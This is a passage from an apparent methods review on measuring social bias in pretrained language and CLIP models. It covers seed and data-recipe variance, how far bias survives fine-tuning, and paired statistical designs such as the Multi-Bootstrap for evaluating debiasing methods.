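Yahia and colleagues scored more than 780 such checkpoints, mainly on StereoSet and the revised CrowS-Pairs. They followed two families of language models through training: OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older Pythia, from EleutherAI. In OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, the scores rose most steeply during the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. In a second run from the same initialisation, with checkpoints saved more often, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1 before training to 57.7 after 20,000 steps, about 1% of pretraining. Pythia 1B's score rose from 43.6 to 51.9 in the first 4,000 steps and finished at 55.9 after 143,000.

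Part of this rise does not come from learning stereotypes. Both models scored well below 50 before training, when their weights were random and they had learned no associations. The untrained OLMo 2 assigned the stereotyping sentence a higher log-probability per byte in only 21% of the pairs about religion. Because the bias score is based on this comparison, an untrained model's score probably depends only on the length and spelling of the words.

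To find out where the learned preferences come from, Yahia and colleagues counted words in samples of the training text. One test sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people, and its counterpart has "diligent" instead. For a group word u and a descriptive word v, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v)) ],

where P(u, v) reflects how often v appears within 40 words of u. The value is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. They then subtracted the value for the anti-stereotypical word from the value for the stereotypical one. From step 2,000 onwards, sentence pairs with a larger difference in the corpus also tended to produce a stronger stereotyped preference in the model, after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. This fits their view that a model picks up stereotypes as part of learning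 which words go together.

A difference in the amount of training text therefore matters most when one of the checkpoints comes from the first few percent of pretraining. Later scores level off but still fluctuate. Pythia 1B scored 54.1 on CrowS-Pairs at step 137,000 and 55.9 at step 143,000, so stopping slightly earlier would have produced a model that scored as less biased.

Midtraining and post-training changed the overall scores little, but some kinds of bias shifted, and not always in the same direction. The average preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. All these results concern sentence probabilities in models of at most 13 billion weights. Yahia and colleagues also tried the question-answering test BBQ, but early checkpoints often favoured one answer letter regardless of the question.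 This can push the bias score towards zero even in a model that is biased on other tests.

Yahia and colleagues also had difficulty matching checkpoints. The released base version of OLMo 2 1B is not the checkpoint from which its developers began post-training, so they had to compare weights to identify the right one. A researcher who downloaded the "base" and "instruct" versions would therefore be comparing two models whose earlier training also differed slightly.

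### Ten runs that differ only in the seed

In 2025, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues published PolyPythias, a suite of fifty pretraining runs of Pythia models. Yahia and colleagues used ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model. These runs had the same architecture, settings and 300 billion tokens of text, and differed only in the seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the data.

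Final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84 to 52.77 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Final StereoSet scores ranged from 56.55 to 59.50, with a standard deviation of 0.84 points. No seed scored nearest 50 on both benchmarks, and the ranking of the seeds changed during training, so a developer can't rely on choosing a "fair" seed.

Scores for single categories varied much more. On the CrowS-Pairs sentences about physical appearance, one run scored 45.83 and another 65.28, a spread of 19.44 points. The category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the two runs differed by 14 pairs. Ten rounds of 72 coin tosses would show about the same spread in the percentage of heads. The spread is therefore weak evidence about what the models learned about appearance, but it is a serious problem for a mitigation study that reports results by category. If the study compares one treated run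 with one untreated run, the seed alone could easily produce a ten-point drop in this category.

### Twenty-five sets of training data

Another suite, DataDecide, varies the training text and keeps the architecture, settings and training length fixed. Yahia and colleagues scored 25 of its models, each with about a billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The table compares the spread of their scores with that of the ten seeds.

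| Score | Items | Ten seeds: standard deviation | Ten seeds: range | 25 data recipes: standard deviation | 25 data recipes: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,677 | 1.21 | 3.94 | 1.77 | 7.75 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 1.31 | 4.38 | 2.76 | 11.56 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 91 | 3.85 | 10.99 | 5.24 | 24.18 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 19.44 | 3.93 | 15.28 |
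| StereoSet, all | 2,106 | 0.84 | 2.94 | 1.14 | 4.32 |
| StereoSet, gender | 255 | 1.36 | 4.71 | 1.65 | 5.49 |

The standard deviations are the fairer comparison, because a range tends to grow with the number of models. They also suggest that a good part of the variation between recipes is chance. Yahia and colleagues scored only one model per recipe, always from the default seed. If the seed affected these models' scores as much as it affected Pythia 410M's, it would account for about 47% of the variance between recipes on CrowS-Pairs (1.21² divided by 1.77²) and 54% on StereoSet. These estimates are rough because the seed effect comes from a smaller model trained on different text. On the CrowS-Pairs gender sentences, the same calculation gives only 23%, so the choice of text probably matters a good deal there. On physical appearance, scores varied more between seeds than between recipes.

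The largest differences came from filtering. A model trained on the web corpus DCLM-Baseline scored 59.15 on CrowS-Pairs, while one trained on a version filtered to the top 3% with a classifier of educational quality scored 52.00. The StereoSet score changed less, from 61.92 to 59.97. The CrowS-Pairs difference is nearly twice the full range of scores across the ten seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The filter was not designed to reduce bias, but a study that debiased the second model and used the first as its baseline would start with a seven-point advantage on CrowS-Pairs.

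Such effects are hard to predict from a description of the data. As noted earlier, changing the quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score on one corpus and lowered it on another. Removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7, another open corpus, brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

Mixing the two corpora gave the following results.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline (rest Dolma 1.7) | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
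|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| 25% | 57.66 | 61.82 |
| 50% | 58.56 | 61.40 |
| 75% | 58.62 | 63.49 |
| 100% | 59.15 | 61.92 |

Yahia and colleagues point out that the StereoSet scores rise and fall as the share of DCLM-Baseline grows. The CrowS-Pairs scores, however, rise at every step. With only one run per mixture and confidence intervals of about two points either way, the fluctuations on StereoSet may be noise around a slight upward trend.

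### What 131 released image-and-text models can show

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to turn images and captions into vectors, placing each image close to its own caption. The versions came from 26 training datasets and 55 architectures, and had between 102 million and 5 billion weights.

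The measure was an embedding association test of the kind described earlier, with pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures in place of mathematics and art. A positive effect size d means, for example, that the model places European American names or faces closer to pleasant things than African American ones. With 26 tests per model, Ghate and colleagues had 3,406 effect sizes, and they fitted a regression that in simplified form is

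d = β₀ + β₁ log(weights) + β₂ architecture + β₃ dataset + β₄ log(dataset size) + test-specific terms + error.

The test-specific terms allow each group of tests to have its own average and its own sensitivity to number of weights and dataset size. The coefficient β₃ estimates how much higher the effect size is for models trained on one family of datasets than for models trained on CC12M, the reference dataset, with number of weights, architecture family and dataset size held constant. CC12M's creators had replaced personal names with a generic "person" token.

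The training dataset was the strongest predictor of bias scores. Models trained on DFN, a dataset selected by a neural network, scored 0.608 higher than models trained on CC12M. Seven other dataset families had significant coefficients between 0.314 and 0.399. Architecture, number of weights and dataset size had no significant effect. An earlier comparison of only nine CLIP models had linked larger datasets to less gender bias, but the larger sample did not show this pattern.

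These coefficients can still reflect differences between models other than their data, because nobody assigned datasets to models at random. OpenAI trained its nine original CLIP models on its own dataset, so the coefficient for that dataset also includes anything else peculiar to OpenAI's training. Heavily filtered datasets tend to be recent, and recent models differ from older ones in many ways. The formula includes dataset size but not developer, release date or length of training. Most datasets come in only one or a few sizes, so it is hard to separate the effect of having more data from the effect of having different data.

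The regression formula has no term for the individual model, so it treats 26 tests of one model almost as if they came from 26 models, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The regression also pools social tests with tests of whether models associate pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons. On those harmless tests, effect sizes were larger in models that performed better (correlations of 0.56 and 0.78). Some of the extra "bias" from quality-filtered datasets may therefore be better learning of ordinary associations.

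Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, avoided comparing developers by studying models trained on a single dataset. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in its images, then counted how often men and women appeared alongside particular categories in the captions. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This result and the word counts of Yahia and colleagues make the training data a very plausible cause. Experiments that deliberately alter the data are needed to measure how much the bias would change if the counts changed.

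### Fine-tuned models with little trace of the starting point

All of the scores so far are for pretrained models. Many studies measure bias after fine-tuning a model for a task, and a difference between two checkpoints may not remain after fine-tuning.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the starting checkpoint by adding random noise to its word vectors, removing a bias-related component from them, or replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones.

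These changes had large effects on the bias of the starting model but little effect on the occupation classifiers. However strong the debiasing was, a surgeon's biography with "he" was still about 1.3 times as likely to be labeled correctly as one with "she". Even without pretraining, the pattern of gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern in the ordinary model. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64, and starting from random weights modestly reduced the median bias.

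In a regression, the fine-tuning data appeared to be the main source. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates. Changing the starting model's bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with a 0.5% change in that ratio. The starting model mattered more in the toxicity task. An increase of one standard deviation in its negative associations with a group was associated with a 3.7% higher false-positive rate, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data.

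The starting checkpoint mattered more when the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the group. After Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay", a randomly initialized classifier lost its usual pattern of bias (correlation 0.09). The pretrained classifier kept its pattern (0.93), evidently because it had learned the associations before fine-tuning.

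Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, reached a similar conclusion for CLIP. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model, so that the combined system could answer questions about pictures and write captions. They kept both models frozen and trained only a small network between them. They used the same data and settings for all ten, so the comparison directly tests whether differences between starting checkpoints persist in the combined system.

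Ramos and colleagues compared bias before and after this training for 28 combinations of measures, tasks and social attributes. Most of the rank correlations were weak, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study could therefore rule out a strong and consistent relationship but not a moderate one.

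Their explanation is that the connecting network makes the ten systems alike by adapting every CLIP model to the same language model. The average similarity between the models' representations of a set of images rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because they had no comparison in which the language model could also change.

The same study shows that differences in bias between untreated models depend on the test images. One CLIP model had the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole image collection but the highest on the collection's pictures of people with guitars.

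### Newer evidence of more transfer

The evidence was mixed even before Steed and colleagues. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with a bias-mitigation objective, then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on another task without any mitigation. The paper found that the reduction in bias could carry over to the new task. Reducing bias during fine-tuning may change a model more deeply than editing its word vectors, which would help explain the different result.

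In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about newer language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. Their method trains a model to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the treated and untreated versions in the same way to predict employment, income or credit risk. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons. They present this as evidence that debiasing a model before fine-tuning makes its later decisions fairer.

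The table shows how much of the effect remained on the income task, measured by the equalized odds gap (differences in error rates between men and women).

| Model | Answer gap before fine-tuning: untreated | Answer gap before fine-tuning: treated | Income task, equalized-odds gap: untreated | Income task, equalized-odds gap: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
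| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 0.315 | 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 0.399 | 0.362 |

The treatment removed 85% to 93% of the gap in the models' answers, but only 7% to 11% of the gap in the income task. In the employment and income tasks, the gaps in equalized odds and in positive predictions always fell, by 2% to 17%. On the smaller credit dataset, the changes were larger but inconsistent. The equalized-odds gap nearly doubled for Llama and roughly halved for Phi-3. These results are closer to those of Steed and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. A large difference between starting checkpoints left a small difference between classifiers, though this time it was fairly consistent.

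Much more remains when users adapt a model only by prompting it, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model linked male and female pronouns to each of 40 occupations. Within each model, the differences between male and female pronouns before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. The correlation was weaker for some other attributes, such as nationality (at least 0.42). Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, and a high correlation across occupations means only that the pattern stayed the same, while the size of the differences could still change. Their average size, which the paper also reports, is more relevant for comparing models.

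| Model | Average gender difference before prompting (%) | After prompting with worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 25.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | 29.15 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 27.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 11.18 |

Prompting reduced the average score for every model, but the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 14.9 to 18.0 points. Llama 3 70B had the lowest score before and after prompting. The order of the other three changed, with Llama 3 8B going from the most biased of the four to the second least biased. So even here, the ranking of starting models only partly predicts the ranking after adaptation.

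General instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, seems to preserve more of the pretrained model's biases than training for one narrow task. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Only one of the 32 was stereotyping, so this is indirect evidence about social bias.

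Models with the same pretrained checkpoint had more similar bias profiles than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups, was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained checkpoint and 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Itzhak and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, which could exaggerate the influence of the pretrained checkpoint, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights.

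### When low transfer protects a comparison

Low transfer reduces the confound only if the intervention comes late enough. Let S be the starting-point effect measured on the pretrained checkpoints, I the effect of the intervention, and t the share of a difference that survives fine-tuning. If researchers apply the intervention during or after fine-tuning, the final gap is roughly I + tS, and the confound disappears as t approaches zero. If they apply it to the pretrained model, fine-tuning weakens its effect too, so the gap is roughly t(I + S).

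In the first invented case from earlier, the intervention contributed −2 points and the starting point −4. With t = 0.1, a late intervention still contributes −2, while the starting point contributes −0.4. An early intervention contributes −0.2 and the starting point −0.4, so two thirds of the gap still comes from the starting point. The calculation assumes that both effects fade at the same rate, which may not be true.

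Researchers also have to estimate t on their own task, since the evidence ranges from almost no transfer in the occupation classifiers to a great deal under prompting. They can do this by fine-tuning both untreated checkpoints on the task and comparing the results. This takes two fine-tuning runs, one of which produces the matched baseline that the study needs anyway.

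## Repeated training runs and paired comparison

A matched baseline removes the effect of the starting point but not the effect of chance. The ten Pythia runs that differed only in their seed had CrowS-Pairs scores spanning almost four points, so an ineffective method could score several points better than its baseline by luck. Researchers can account for this by repeating the training, and they usually need fewer repeats if each treated run is paired with an untreated run from the same starting point.

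### One trained model or the procedure that made it

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. A researcher measures a gender bias of 0.35 in a BERT checkpoint and 0.25 after applying a debiasing method. Hoping to reduce the bias further, the researcher trains a new model with the method applied from the start, but measures 0.30. The method may work less well that way, or the new run may have had unlucky random initial weights.

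Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, a single trained model, from the procedure, which includes the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss. A company choosing between two finished models, as in the earlier example, only needs to know about those two models. The claim that counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reduces gender bias in BERT is about a procedure, and one training run gives only a single sample of that procedure's results.

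To make such claims testable, they trained BERT 25 times with different seeds, for two million steps each, and released all 25 checkpoints. Tang and Jiang (2022) compared five of these runs in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*. For 923 professions, they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". Between any two runs, these ratios had a correlation of only about 0.60, so models with the same architecture and training text differed noticeably in which jobs they associated with men.

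### Three designs and the conclusions they permit

The simplest design compares several runs of a new procedure with a fixed baseline, a single model that nobody has retrained. This can show that the new procedure usually beats that model, but not that it beats the procedure that produced the baseline, since another run of that procedure might have scored differently. For instance, the 25 new models beat Google's original BERT by 1.9 to 2.9 points on a question-answering test, but the original could have been an unlucky run. The 2022 distillation studies used the public DistilGPT-2 and DistilBERT as fixed baselines.

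In a paired comparison, each treated model has an untreated partner from the same pretraining seed. Typically, researchers take a set of pretrained checkpoints and apply the intervention to a copy of each. The average difference between partners estimates the intervention's effect on models pretrained the same way, and the individual differences show how consistent that effect is. The conclusion covers only the pretraining procedure that produced the checkpoints, so an effect on BERT may not hold for GPT-2.

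In an unpaired comparison, both sides have several runs, but individual runs on one side aren't matched to runs on the other, for example because the two architectures differ. Researchers can estimate the difference between the two averages, usually with a wider margin of error than a paired comparison would give, but they can't tell whether a given checkpoint would have improved. Sellam and colleagues assume here that the errors in the two averages are uncorrelated. This assumption is conservative unless seeds that do well under one procedure tend to do badly under the other, which they see little reason to expect.

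### The Multi-Bootstrap

A bias score depends on which seeds the researchers happened to use and on which test items they happened to include. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues introduced with the checkpoints, allows for both by drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Record every model's result on every test item. If there are several fine-tuned models for one pretraining seed, average over them.
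2. Draw a new set of seeds from the old one at random, with replacement. With 25 seeds, this means 25 draws, so some seeds appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Separately, draw a new set of test items in the same way.
4. Recompute the average score of the treated and untreated models using only the drawn seeds and items, and subtract one from the other. In a paired comparison, both averages use the same drawn seeds. In an unpaired one, each side has its own draw. The test items are the same for both sides either way.
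5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.

The middle 95% of the resulting differences form a 95% confidence interval. The one-sided p-value is the share of differences with the wrong sign, such as an increase in bias when the method should reduce it.

The mathematical guarantee assumes a score that is an average over test items, though Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many other scores too. It also requires many seeds and many items. With only three seeds, resampling can produce just ten different sets, so the interval is weak evidence of how other training runs would score.

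### Why pairing narrows the error

Let s1 be the standard deviation of the treated models' scores across seeds, s2 that of the untreated models, and r the correlation between the scores of partners. The variance of the mean difference over n runs per arm is

(s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2) / n.

In an unpaired comparison, r is zero and the last term disappears. When r is positive, pairing reduces the variance because the two models in a pair share some of the same random variation. For example, if a seed produces a model that scores two points too high, and its treated copy also scores two points too high as a result, the errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If r were negative, pairing would increase the variance.

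The ten Pythia runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs. If treated runs vary just as much, the difference between one untreated and one treated run, unpaired, has a variance of 1.21² + 1.21² = 2.93 and a standard deviation of 1.71, so 95% of measured differences fall within 1.96 × 1.71, or about 3.4 points, of the true effect. If the two runs are paired and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 2.93 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.59, and the 95% range narrows to about 1.5 points either way. An unpaired study would need five runs per arm to match that precision.

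The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. A study with one pair can't estimate it, because a single difference doesn't show how much the difference would vary from pair to pair. The study therefore can't claim the range of 1.5 points as its own error bar.

The standard deviation of 1.21 is uncertain too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) derives similar thresholds for comparing interpretability tools, and uses a larger multiplier than 1.96 when the standard deviation comes from only a few runs. For ten runs the multiplier is 2.26, which widens the unpaired range from 3.4 to 3.9 points. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the paper that released the Pythia runs, identifies two of the ten as outliers with sudden jumps in their training loss, so ordinary runs may vary less.

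With several pairs, a researcher doesn't need to know r because the standard deviation of the differences already reflects it. The table shows the typical 95% range, in points either way, for the same figures of 1.21 and 0.8. The last two columns apply when the researcher must estimate the spread from the study's own runs.

| Runs per arm | Unpaired, spread known | Paired, spread known | Unpaired, spread estimated | Paired, spread estimated |
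|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.5 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, argues that pairing loses nothing even if the correlation (r) is zero. That is true of the variance, but pairing can widen a confidence interval based on few runs. Three pairs provide only three differences from which to estimate the spread, while an unpaired analysis can use all six scores. Pairing narrows the usual interval only if r is above roughly 0.6 with three runs per arm, or roughly 0.14 with ten.

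Some significance tests can't reach significance with only a few runs. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes training both models with the same seeds, then randomly flipping the signs of the differences between their paired scores to see how often chance gives an average as large as the observed one. In one test with three seeds, a change to a news classifier raised its accuracy by 1.03 points on average, with a bootstrap interval of 0.76 to 1.20, but the p-value was 0.24. Three differences allow only eight patterns of signs, so a two-sided p-value can't fall much below 0.25 however large the effect. It takes six seeds to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since five give a minimum of about 0.06, although Du considers the test's caution a virtue and expects it to detect moderate effects with five or more.

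### CDA on 25 checkpoints

Sellam and colleagues used their 25 checkpoints to test a version of CDA that randomly swaps gendered pronouns in the pretraining text. They continued pretraining each checkpoint on the altered text for 50,000 steps, and they also trained 25 new models on that text from scratch for two million steps each.

They measured bias in coreference, which Lu and colleagues had also used to test CDA. For each pretrained model, they trained five small coreference classifiers with different seeds, keeping the BERT weights frozen. They tested the classifiers on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the system's gender leanings and the actual gender balance in US employment statistics. A score of zero means the system's leanings don't follow the statistics.

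| Comparison | Score | First model | Second model | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then 50,000 steps of CDA (paired) | Bias | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Original, then 50,000 steps of CDA (paired) | Accuracy | 0.626 | 0.623 | −0.004 | 0.210 |
| 50,000 steps of CDA, against CDA from scratch (unpaired) | Bias | 0.256 | 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| 50,000 steps of CDA, against CDA from scratch (unpaired) | Accuracy | 0.623 | 0.622 | −0.001 | 0.416 |

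The untreated models' bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, and the scores of models given 50,000 steps of CDA ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4. Comparing each treated model with its own starting checkpoint shows that the score fell for most seeds, and the average fall of 0.162 is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing only the two ranges could easily hide this effect because they overlap.

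Training from scratch produced a slightly lower average than the 50,000 extra steps, but the difference of 0.064 was not significant. Sellam and colleagues repeated this analysis while resampling only the seeds, which gave a p-value of 0.005, and only the occupations, which gave 0.053. Researchers who ignored the small number of occupations would have concluded that training from scratch worked better. The p-value of 0.005 is valid, but only for a claim about these 60 occupations. More seeds would do little to support a claim about occupations in general.

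Comparing only one checkpoint per condition could have given a misleading estimate of CDA's effect. In a separate check with 25 coreference classifiers per checkpoint, the untreated model from seed 0 scored 0.368 and the untreated model from seed 1 scored 0.571. The gap of 0.203 between them is larger than CDA's average effect. Suppose CDA lowers both scores by 0.162. A study that treated seed 1 and used seed 0 as its baseline would compare 0.409 with 0.368 and conclude that CDA slightly increases bias. With the roles reversed, it would compare 0.206 with 0.571 and report more than twice the true benefit.

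These two seeds are not unusual. The average score per checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds, so two unrelated runs will often differ by 0.2, and about 95% of such differences will fall between -0.30 and 0.30. Even a paired study of a single checkpoint could have used one of the few that CDA didn't help.

Pairing and repetition don't remove confounds that are the same in every run. The paired baseline stopped at two million steps, while its partner trained for another 50,000. Nobody continued the original checkpoints for 50,000 steps on unaltered text, so the fall of 0.162 includes any effect of further training itself. That effect is probably small, since the extra steps add only 2.5% to the training, but the study doesn't measure it. The models trained on CDA text from scratch also had 20 hidden words per text to predict, while the original 25 had up to 80. Twenty-five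 runs per arm estimate the combined effect precisely but can't separate its parts.

### Recent bias studies that repeat training

In an earlier benchmark of speech recognisers, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy found that audio compression predicted fairness across accents better than model size did. That result was confounded because the models also differed in architecture and training data. To test it in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), they fine-tuned a single model, with about two billion weights, at five levels of compression and with up to six seeds, keeping the data and starting weights the same.

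Their main score was the gap in word error rate between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced set of three compression levels and three seeds, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this score and compression for 8.3%. For the gap between accents, the seed accounted for 91.0% and compression for 1.1%, although the seed's effect fell just short of significance. Compression accounted for more of the variation than the seed in the gaps between genders (87.5%) and between age groups (90.8%).

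Ordinary quality checks would not have shown how much the seed mattered, because the six seeds' error rates differed by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data. On a more varied set of volunteers' recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first set did worst. For Black speakers, the seeds' error rates spanned 4.68 points, while the usual confidence interval, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Doubling the training data and making it more diverse reduced the seed's influence on most scores without removing it.

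Ginjala and colleagues turn this into a rule for interpreting single-run results. Two systems must differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2, the unpaired calculation above). For the ethnicity gap, the threshold is 0.30. They warn that such thresholds are accurate only to an order of magnitude and that researchers should re-estimate them for each setting.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of r, which is rare for a fairness study. If the same seeds score high at every compression level, runs that share a seed are correlated. The intraclass correlation calculated from the published shares is about 0.9 for the ethnicity gap, 0.6 for gender and 0.3 for age, but these estimates are very rough because they rest on only three seeds. Sharma measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 seeds, but in a simulated economy with and without a basic income. A value of 0.8 is therefore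 plausible for some scores and too optimistic for others.

The correlation probably also depends on what the paired runs share. In the CDA study, they shared a fully pretrained checkpoint. In the speech study, all runs had the same starting weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off left 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap, which suggests that order matters most. This is a problem for pairing two pretraining runs by seed number, because CDA can add sentences as well as change them. If it adds them, the two runs no longer train on the same text in the same order and may have little in common beyond their initial weights.

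There is some disagreement about what variation between seeds means. van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the large differences in gender-bias scores between Pythia runs reflect small or poor benchmarks, and that the models may not differ in bias. In the speech study, however, when Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22, even though the confidence interval became nine times narrower. Much of that variation, though, reflected how accurate each run was overall. Whatever causes the variation, a mitigation method has to produce a difference larger than the variation between seeds.

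A few runs can be enough to distinguish a large effect from variation between seeds. *CAMEO* (2026) tests a way of training skin-diagnosis models to ignore the skin tone around a lesion, with five seeds each for the treated model and the baseline. When the test images had swapped backgrounds, accuracy fell by 0.082 for the baseline and by 0.021 for the treated model, with standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.022. Even without pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.061 ± 0.04, which excludes zero. In a further control, random backgrounds made the model as robust as realistic skin tones did, so the benefit seems to come from varying the background rather than from the skin tones themselves.

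In some studies, the seeds vary only the output of a finished model, as in the evaluation runs by Gupta and colleagues. *FairImagen* (2025) reports standard deviations over ten such seeds for a method that reduces bias in image generators. This is reasonable for a method that does not change the weights, but it does not show how the method would perform on a second generator trained in the same way.

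### The cost of repetition and some cheaper options

The usual objection to repeated training runs is the amount of compute they need. One MultiBERTs pretraining run took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, so the 25 CDA models trained from scratch took about 43,000. BERT is tiny by current standards, and pretraining a leading model 25 times to put error bars on a bias score would be impractical.

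The objection is much weaker when the intervention comes after pretraining. If each step took the same time, 50,000 steps of CDA on all 25 existing checkpoints required about 1,080 chip-hours, less than a single pretraining run. This comparison also gave the clearer result.

Researchers who have to pretrain can repeat only the runs behind their most important result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which is not about bias, takes this approach to test whether language models benefit from a first round of training on artificial symbol sequences. Most of its results come from single runs, but one key setting, a model with three billion weights, has three seeds per arm. For each category of practical task, the effect had the same direction in all three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could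 have shown either a loss or a gain. The other settings have no error bars of their own.

Another option is to use small models. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, pretrained compact BERT-like models, including some with CDA, in about 30 GPU-hours each, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They repeated the CDA run with four seeds and found only minor variation. They don't describe repeating the untreated baseline, so it is unknown how much the difference between the two varies across seeds. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then confirming those methods on larger models. Small models can't show how much the seed affects results at full size.

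Public seed suites let researchers skip pretraining, as Yahia and colleagues did. PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also uses an older suite of GPT-2 models with five seeds at each of two sizes, but leaves out one seed because of a known fault. These suites suit any method that starts from a finished checkpoint, since each seed can be compared before and after the method is applied. Changes to the pretraining data still need new runs. The models are also small and ageing. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights, and van der Wal and colleagues note that the ten seeds of a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model in another study were never released.

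Repeating only the fine-tuning takes the least compute. Itzhak and colleagues did this with three seeds because they considered repeated pretraining too expensive. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and for some biases the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. The three-seed averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These repeats show how stable the result is for one pretrained checkpoint, but not how another pretraining run would have turned out.

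The MultiBERTs data show roughly how much this leaves out. The average scores per checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.11. It would have been about 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference and only the coreference training had varied, so around four fifths of the variance in these averages came from pretraining.

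## Experiments that match the training data and the starting checkpoint

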